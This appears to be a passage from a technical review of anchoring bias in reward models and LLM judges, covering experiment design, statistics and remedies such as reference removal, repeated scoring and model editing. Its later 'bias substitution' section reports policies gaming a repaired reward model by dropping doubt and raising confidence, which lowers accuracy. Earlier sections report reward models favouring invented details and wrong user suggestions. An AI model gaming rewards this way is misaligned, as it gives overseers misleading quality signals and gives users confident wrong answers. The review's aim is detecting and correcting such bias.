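Treating questions that share a source text as independent can make the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. In an anchoring experiment, all the responses and references for one prompt are related in the same way.

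A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts handles this. It draws prompts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeps every score that belongs to each prompt, and recomputes all five quantities. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of each quantity's values gives its interval. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) includes this kind of bootstrap and can also correct for the number of comparisons, which is important when an experiment has half a dozen conditions and five outcomes.

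The bootstrap can't make up for having too few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against confidence intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and reports that they also fail for clustered questions. With five repeats and the values of τ and σ used above, detecting a mean shift of 0.1 points 80% of the time takes about 235 prompts. With 400 prompts and one pair each, a reversal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

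Lowering the model's temperature to get steadier scores is a mistake, unless training will use the lower temperature too. Miller shows that a lower temperature can shift the average score and increase the variation between prompts. If the model writes a score without reasoning first, a better method is to calculate the expected score from the probability of each possible score, which removes the sampling noise.

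### Pairwise models

A pairwise reward model always needs a competing response, so it can't be tested without a reference. Irrelevant text is a poor choice of competing response because any sensible response should beat it. Researchers can instead have the model compare responses A and B separately with the same reference, in both orders, and average each response's log-odds of winning across the two orders.

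A mean shift is legitimate here because a stronger reference is harder to beat, so anchoring shows up as a change in the gap between A's log-odds of winning and B's. Suppose A beats a weak reference 95% of the time and B beats it 90% of the time, a gap of 0.75. Against a strong reference, A wins 30% of the time and B wins 35%, so the gap is −0.23 and the order has reversed. If the gap had stayed at 0.75 with A still winning 30%, B would have won 17%.

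Comparing A and B directly provides a baseline, as in the log-odds consistency test. If a result disagrees with this baseline, human labels show which verdict is wrong.

If the model reasons before its verdict, the verdict's probability collapses to nearly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds computed from it unusable. Evaluators can instead repeat each comparison and calculate the log-odds from the number of times each response wins. Adding half a win to each side keeps the result finite when one response wins every time.

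A test needs several references at each quality level, because any single text has its own quirks. Using several also matches training methods such as RRC, in which Wang and colleagues took all the anchors from one fixed model. Averaging over anchors partly cancels their individual quirks but not traits they all share.

Researchers can test for an effect of shared habits by ranking the same responses twice, first by their wins against eight references from one model and then against eight equally good references from another. Some pairs will change order by chance. Comparing the rankings from two sets of references by the same model shows how many such reversals to expect.

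When a generative reward model reads several responses together, an experimenter can keep A and B in the prompt and vary a third text, which makes all the conditions in the first table possible again.

### Scalar models that read a conversation

For a scalar reward model that accepts a whole conversation, the reference can go in an earlier turn. The user asks a question, the assistant answers with the reference, the user asks the assistant to answer the question again, and the model scores A or B as the new reply. The second request must not change what counts as a good answer. A request like "Make it shorter" would change this and justify different scores.

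Here the irrelevant condition is an earlier exchange on another subject, with the same number of turns and tokens. It shows how much of the shift comes from the longer conversation alone. In the labelled condition, the user can say "I'd give that 2 out of 5" or "I'd give that 5 out of 5" after the same earlier answer.

Scalar scores have no natural units, so a raw shift of 0.5 can't be compared across models. Dividing the shift by the typical spread of the model's scores for different responses to one prompt makes it comparable. A shift of 0.5 is minor if the spread is 4 points, but larger than most differences between responses if the spread is 0.3 points. For a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two responses' scores also converts directly to a probability, so a gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

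The same input gives the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the researcher can spend the whole budget on more prompts instead of repeated scoring. A useful check is to run the experiment once with only the original question and the response as input. The shift should be zero, and any other result means that the software is passing the reference to the model by mistake.

### Counterfactual response pairs

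Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a method for discovering features that a trained reward model wrongly favours. A language model proposes candidate features, and another rewrites responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The bias strength of a feature is the average difference in reward between the two versions:

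$$\text{bias strength} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x, y^{+}) - s(x, y^{-})\big]$$

where y⁺ has the feature and y⁻ does not. The feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers it on average but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it.

They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, a leading scalar reward model. When users asked about events that never happened, adding invented details to the answer raised its reward by an average of 2.52 points, although Claude preferred the version with those details in only 15.6% of pairs. In answers to political questions, the reward model favoured triple spaces between words. It strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so an anchoring experiment should also report results by type of prompt.

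The method changes the response and never the text beside it, so it would miss anchoring entirely. Combining it with a reference would fill an important gap, because it could show whether a reward model favours responses that resemble the reference. This requires two versions of the reference as well, r⁺ with the feature and r⁻ without it:

$$D = \big[s(y^{+} \mid r^{+}) - s(y^{-} \mid r^{+})\big] - \big[s(y^{+} \mid r^{-}) - s(y^{-} \mid r^{-})\big]$$

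Suppose adding a numbered list to a response raises its score by 0.5 when the reference has a list and by 0.1 when it doesn't. The difference, D, is 0.4, which means that the model rewards lists more when the reference has one. The subtraction cancels out any general preference for lists. A negative D would mean that the model rewards differing from the reference.

Rewriting can change more than the chosen feature. To limit this risk, Wang and colleagues used three rewriting models from different companies and checked that the results were consistent. An anchoring experiment could likewise use several models to rewrite its references and compare the results. The judge that decides which version is better should not see a reference, because it might bias the judge's decision too.

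### Statistical tests for lost confidence

*Reward Auditor* provides a significance test for trained reward models. For each pair of responses, A and B, it converts the score gap into a confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that A is better. It then recalculates the confidence after a change to the prompt or the responses and subtracts the new value from the old one. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation.

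If the change has no systematic effect, each difference should be as likely to be positive as negative. The test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. A correction limits false positives from testing ten kinds of change at once.

None of the ten changes adds a reference, but the same test would work if one did. It would still miss some kinds of anchoring. In the worked example, the confidence that A is better falls from 0.60 with no reference to 0.55 with the weak answer as the reference and 0.48 with the strong one. The test detects the shrinking gap between A and B but misses the mean shift of −0.95, because it uses only the difference between their scores.

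The test also detects only falls in confidence. Reformatting responses in Markdown made the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 more confident, with an effect size of 0.49, but the test did not flag the change. It would also miss a reference that exaggerates the gap between two responses. A two-sided test would fix this, but no test of the average can detect a reference that helps A on half the prompts and hurts it equally on the rest. Measuring the share of reversed pairs can detect that kind of effect.

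*Reward Auditor* also offers some evidence that this sort of measurement predicts training results. The researchers took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies, one on clean data and the other with the ten kinds of change added. The higher the measured risk, the worse the policy trained with the changes did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes probably strengthened the correlation, and none of the training runs tested references.

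### Mutual information

A measure based on mutual information can detect effects that an average hides. Soatto (2022), in *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor*, asked people and GPT-3 what hourly wage would be fair for a warehouse-type job, after telling most of them a minimum wage. People's answers averaged $19.55 with no stated minimum and $15.24 with a stated minimum of $5. At an unrealistic minimum of $50, their answers averaged $49.64 but split into two groups, around $22 and $58.

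A generative reward model might likewise follow a reference in some runs and ignore it in others. Mutual information would register this, because it compares whole distributions:

$$I(S; R) = \sum_{r} P(r) \sum_{s} P(s \mid r) \log \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)}$$

Here S is the score and R is the reference. The result is zero only if the scores have the same distribution for every reference.

Soatto's version replaces P(s) with the distribution of answers given without an anchor. He equates the result with mutual information, but the two are equal only if answers without an anchor have the same distribution as all the anchored answers combined. If every reference lowered a score from 4 to 3, the mutual information would be zero because the score wouldn't depend on which reference was present, but Soatto's measure would be positive. For reward models, his version is better for detecting whether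 the presence of a reference changes the scores, while mutual information isolates the effect of which reference is used.

Neither version shows the direction of a shift. Suppose a response always scores 4.1 beside a weak answer and 3.0 beside a strong one, and the two references are equally common. The mutual information is then log 2, or 0.69. Swapping the two scores would turn contrast into assimilation but leave the mutual information unchanged. It would also be 0.69 if the scores were 3.60 and 3.61, unless the researcher grouped similar scores first. This makes the measure especially misleading for a scalar reward model, whose score for a given input doesn't vary.

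The measure also counts justified influence as anchoring. A correct reference is a good reason to lower the score of a wrong response, just as a legal minimum wage of $20 is a good reason to stop answering $15. A harmless offset also produces as much mutual information as a shift that reorders the responses. The mutual information between the reference and which of the two responses wins would be more useful for training, since an offset doesn't change the winner.

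## What reduces anchoring, and what does it cost?

Removing the reference from the model's input is the only sure way to stop anchoring at scoring time. But this also discards any useful information in the reference, and LLM judges then give many responses the same high score. Averaging over several references keeps some of that information but takes many more model calls. Developers can also retrain or edit the reward model, though most experiments with this approach have tested it on other biases.

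### Taking the reference out

In a revision loop, removing the reference means deleting the old score before the judge grades the new draft. The attempt number should go too, because Kapetanovic and colleagues always added it together with the old score, so their results can't separate the two effects. There is also little reason to keep the revision notice, which they also tested by itself, because it gives no information about the new draft's quality.

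In experiments on LLM judges, neither a warning nor chain-of-thought prompting reduced the total shift in numerical scores. Temperature made little difference either, as scores dropped by an average of 0.21 to 0.27 points at every temperature from 0 to 2. Averaging repeated scores doesn't help, because it reduces random variation but leaves any shift that all the scores share.

Removing the reference leaves judges with nothing to compare, and they crowd their scores near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured this on 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in only 50.1% of pairs. It gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs and scored the rejected response higher in 7.4%.

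When Llama's two scores differed, they agreed with GPT-4 about 87% of the time. The main problem is that the scores were often tied, which leaves GRPO with less to learn from. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27.1% but raised reversals to 11.7%.

### Finer scores without a reference

Some ties arise because a judge's written score hides what the judge has computed. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5. For response B, the probabilities are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3. A judge that writes its most probable score gives both responses a 4. Weighting each possible score n by its probability separates them:

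$$S = \sum_{n} n\,P(n \mid \text{prompt, response})$$

Response A now gets 4.4 and response B gets 3.6. The study calls such information "latent". It also tested linear probes, small classifiers that predict quality from the judge's internal activations just before it writes a score. The table shows each judge's average accuracy at picking the preferred response on ten benchmarks, with ties between written scores broken at random.

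| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted score | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 73% |

Weighting improved three of the five judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 14B much worse, because its token probabilities were a poor guide to quality. It also failed completely on Prometheus, the specialised judge, because Prometheus didn't follow the instruction to write only a score. Probes worked for both Qwen3 14B and Prometheus, but they require training data and access to the model's activations.

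Some of the probe results look too good. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, Prometheus scored 54% with written scores and 79% with a probe. Because that jump is so large for a small model, the probe may be using some cue other than quality.

Finer scores also don't make absolute scores more accurate. On benchmarks where people or GPT-4 had rated single responses, Llama's average correlation with those ratings was 0.61 for written scores and 0.60 for weighted ones. Weighting is therefore useful for ranking responses, but gives little reason to trust a fixed acceptance threshold more. It also can't prevent anchoring when the judge is still given a reference, since the reference affects the probabilities and activations too.

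Repeated scoring is a simpler way to break ties. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 grade four responses to each of 1,753 prompts, one response at a time, from 1 to 10. A prompt counted as correct only if the best response scored higher than the other three. Averaging eight scores per response reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and three scores gave most of the benefit. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for reading the input once.

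They also tried anchoring the judge on purpose, by adding a scored example from a different question to the prompt. With one score per response, this raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. An example from another category of question worked as well as one from the same category, so the benefit probably came from showing the judge how to use the scale. With eight scores per response, the example added almost nothing. If a reference's only job is to steady the scale, repeated scoring can replace it. (The authors work for Composo AI, an evaluation company, and tested only LLM judges.)

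### Training a model to grade alone

A reward model can learn from comparisons without making any when it scores. *IRPM* trains a generative reward model that reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score. Its training data consists of ordinary preference pairs, and each training step works as follows:

1. The model grades the preferred response four times and the rejected response four times, always reading one response at a time.
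2. The training program averages each group of four scores.
3. A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise.
4. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the preferred response's average, and −1 otherwise.
5. GRPO reinforces the critiques and scores that earned more than others in their group.

Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 8 (average 7.25), and the rejected response gets 8, 5, 6 and 5 (average 6). The preferred response's 6 and the rejected response's 8 each receive −1, and the other six scores receive +1. When the data includes the strength of each preference, the method requires a wider margin for stronger preferences.

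The resulting model was nearly as accurate as comparable pairwise models. When the researchers trained both kinds on the same data, the 32-billion-parameter IRPM model averaged 77.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise model and 71.6% for a scalar one. But the pairwise model scored 4.7 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to superficial style, and 3.5 points lower on JudgeBench.

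IRPM still gave tied scores in 8.2% of cases, but averaging eight scores reduced this to 0.47%. The averaged scores were 81.4% accurate across four benchmarks, compared with 81.8% for the best pairwise model in the comparison.

For a group of eight samples, IRPM needs eight calls, while a pairwise method that compares each sample with four others needs 32. In a training run with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, IRPM raised accuracy on a subset of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, from 47.9% to 54.0%. The researchers didn't test anchoring, but a reference response can't anchor a model that reads only the prompt and one response.

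### Keeping the reference and controlling it

Some references are too useful to remove, such as a verified answer to a question the judge cannot answer. The precaution that takes the least compute is to use the same reference for all samples of a prompt. This adds no model calls and lets GRPO cancel any offset that the reference adds equally to every sample's score, but it doesn't remove effects that vary with the response.

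Averaging over both orders of a pair removes a constant position bias but not anchoring, because the model reads the reference in both orders. For example, a reference that makes long responses look better can do so from either position.

Averaging over several references can reduce interactions. Suppose that each reference adds an error to each response's score, that these errors have a standard deviation of σ, and that two references' errors for the same response have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error over K references is then

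$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Adding references shrinks only the second term. The table shows how often such errors would reverse the order of two responses whose true scores differ by 1 point, if σ is 0.8 and the errors are normally distributed and independent between the two responses.

| Number of references | Reversals if ρ = 0 | Reversals if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
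| 4 | 4% | 13% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 11% |

Four references remove most of the reversals if their errors are unrelated, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the reversals remain even with 16 references. References written by one model probably share habits and therefore errors, so four references from four different models may be better than 16 from one. This is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result.

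The number of calls rises quickly, as this table shows for a group of eight samples.

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Grade each sample alone | 8 |
| One reference, one order | 8 |
| One reference, both orders | 16 |
| Four references, two always shown first and two always second | 32 |
| Four references, both orders | 64 |
| Grade each sample alone, eight times | 64 |

The grader also processes two responses per comparison instead of one, so 64 comparisons use more than eight times as much compute as eight separate grades. With the same 64 calls, a developer could grade each sample alone eight times, which reduces random variation and can't introduce anchoring. A fair test of reference averaging should compare it with this option, not with a single grade per sample.

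Skipping the second order is often the easiest way to reduce computation, because a constant position bias mostly cancels if every sample is compared with the same references in the same positions. Running both orders is still worthwhile if the position bias depends on the response's content.

How good the reference should be depends on its use. Verified full-mark answers are best for grading against an answer key, since agreement with human scores was highest or nearly highest with full-mark references, but verifying them takes work. A reference used as an opponent in pairwise training should instead be close to the policy's current level, because a policy that always loses gets no useful signal.

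### Retraining the reward model

A developer who wants to keep the reference can also train the reward model to use it properly, and one way is to vary the reference's superficial features independently of which response is better. For example, the reference might match the preferred response's layout in half of the training pairs and the rejected response's in the other half. Matching layout then no longer predicts the label, so training does not teach the model to reward it.

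Kumar, He and colleagues found that training reward models on pairs containing random identity sentences made the models less sensitive to such sentences. This is the nearest evidence on reducing anchoring, but the sentences were part of the responses, so the result may not carry over to references.

The share of wrong references in the training data should be close to the share the reward model will be given in use. If half the references in training are wrong, the model learns to give references little weight, and will later disregard a reliable answer key.

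Offsets cancel in the Bradley-Terry loss, so varied references teach the model to avoid only interactions. A system with a fixed acceptance mark needs protection from offsets too. The developer can add a penalty for any change in score between two irrelevant references, r and r′:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_a \mid r) - s(y_b \mid r)\big) + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_a,\, y_b\}} \big(s(y \mid r) - s(y \mid r')\big)^2$$

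Here y_a is the preferred response, y_b is the rejected one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If changing the irrelevant text lowers both scores by 1 point, the first term doesn't change but the penalty rises from 0 to 2λ.

The penalty requires scoring each response twice during training but adds no computation afterwards. The two texts must be irrelevant, because a correct answer used as a reference should lower a wrong response's score. If λ is too large, the model could also learn to ignore every reference or compress all its scores. The argument for the penalty is based on the form of the loss, so a developer should test it with the measurements described earlier before relying on it.

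### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit a finished scalar reward model instead of retraining it. They collect the model's final internal vectors for texts with an unwanted feature and for matching texts without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction p. They then remove the part of every vector h that lies along p:

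$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

When the reward is a linear function of h with weights w, the edit has the same effect as replacing w with w − (w·p)p, so it adds almost no computation to scoring.

The method worked well against length bias in several of the five reward models tested. On school maths problems, one model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy. The edit raised the rate for wordy answers to 76% and hardly changed the rate for concise ones. The method also nearly eliminated an average penalty of 23 percentage points for correct answers that expressed uncertainty.

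Editing several biases at once lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But accuracy doesn't measure the size of score gaps, and in one Skywork model the average gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.0. GRPO would mostly undo this by rescaling the scores, but in PPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the smaller gaps would act like a much stronger penalty.

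The paper also reports an "answer-order" bias, which concerns where the correct option appears in a question's list of options, such as A or D in a multiple-choice question. The reward model still reads one response at a time, so the result provides no evidence about the effect of response order in pairwise comparison.

Fein and colleagues didn't test reference responses, but their method could be adapted to them. To target a reordering effect, a developer would have to remove a direction built from differences between responses, such as how much more a numbered list changes h when the reference also has a list than when it doesn't. Removing the direction of the average change in h when a reference is added would only cancel the average shift in score, which GRPO largely removes anyway if all samples share the reference.

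A user's suggested answer in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is X", resembles an unreliable reference answer. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, adding a wrong suggestion made them favour the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones or brought other losses. A reference answer could well cause the same difficulty, since a reward model is supposed to agree with a correct reference.

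### Why a repair needs a training run

A repaired reward model can pass every test on a fixed set of responses and still train a worse policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give an example with a trained scalar reward model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They used GRPO to train a small Llama model, with a per-token penalty to shorten its answers.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
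|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length and reward models tend to give them lower scores, so a policy trained to be brief drops them first. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a check limited to those would have missed the damage.

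Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. It happens because training moves the policy towards responses that the test set may not contain. They prove that, in some cases, no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a real repair from a substitution, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test the same and changes only the model from which training starts. It shows only that fixed tests can fail, and in *Reward Auditor* such tests predicted training results fairly well.

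An average over many prompts can also hide a bias within each prompt. In one re-test, a published length correction cut the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. An anchoring correction could fail in the same way if it removed the average shift across prompts but left the order of responses to each prompt distorted. The same researchers had more encouraging results when they re-tested the direction-removal method, which improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the other.

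If a developer removes a reward model's preference for responses that share the reference's layout, the policy might substitute another way to raise its score, such as copying the reference's tone or writing with more confidence. Every test of layout would still show that the anchoring repair had succeeded.

To detect this, a developer can train one policy with the original reward model and another with the repaired one, then compare them on correctness, length, confidence, agreement with users and, for anchoring, resemblance to the references. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the check with at least two starting models from different families. Instead of a full training run, the developer can use each reward model to select the best of many samples, which takes less compute. The comparison should use human labels or verified answers, because a judge that reads the same references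 could share the bias.

### Choosing a remedy

When a program can verify an answer, such as a number or code with tests, the program should decide correctness, and the reward model doesn't need a reference. When wording varies too much for a program, a verified reference is usually worth keeping, especially on questions the judge can't answer by itself. All samples should be scored against the same reference, and an answer that doesn't match it should get a second check instead of an automatic rejection. If the answer key contains more mistakes than the judge makes on its own, it is better to remove the reference.

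Open-ended writing has many good answers, so a single reference is a poor standard. A sensible default is to grade each response alone several times and average the scores, or to use a model trained to grade responses separately, like IRPM. Comparison may still be better, since LLM judges were more accurate on ordinary chat answers when they compared answers than when they graded each one alone. A developer who chooses comparison should use several references from different models, close to the policy in quality, and use the same references for all samples. With a few hundred human-labeled pairs, the developer can check which option is more accurate for the same number of calls.

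In a revision loop, the judge should receive the current draft without the old score, the attempt number or the previous verdict. The system can store the old score and calculate the improvement after the judge has finished. If earlier criticism contains a specific requirement, such as "the function must handle an empty list", the developer can add it to the rubric without mentioning that an earlier draft failed it. These changes take no extra calls, though scoring each draft three times would make small improvements easier to distinguish from noise.
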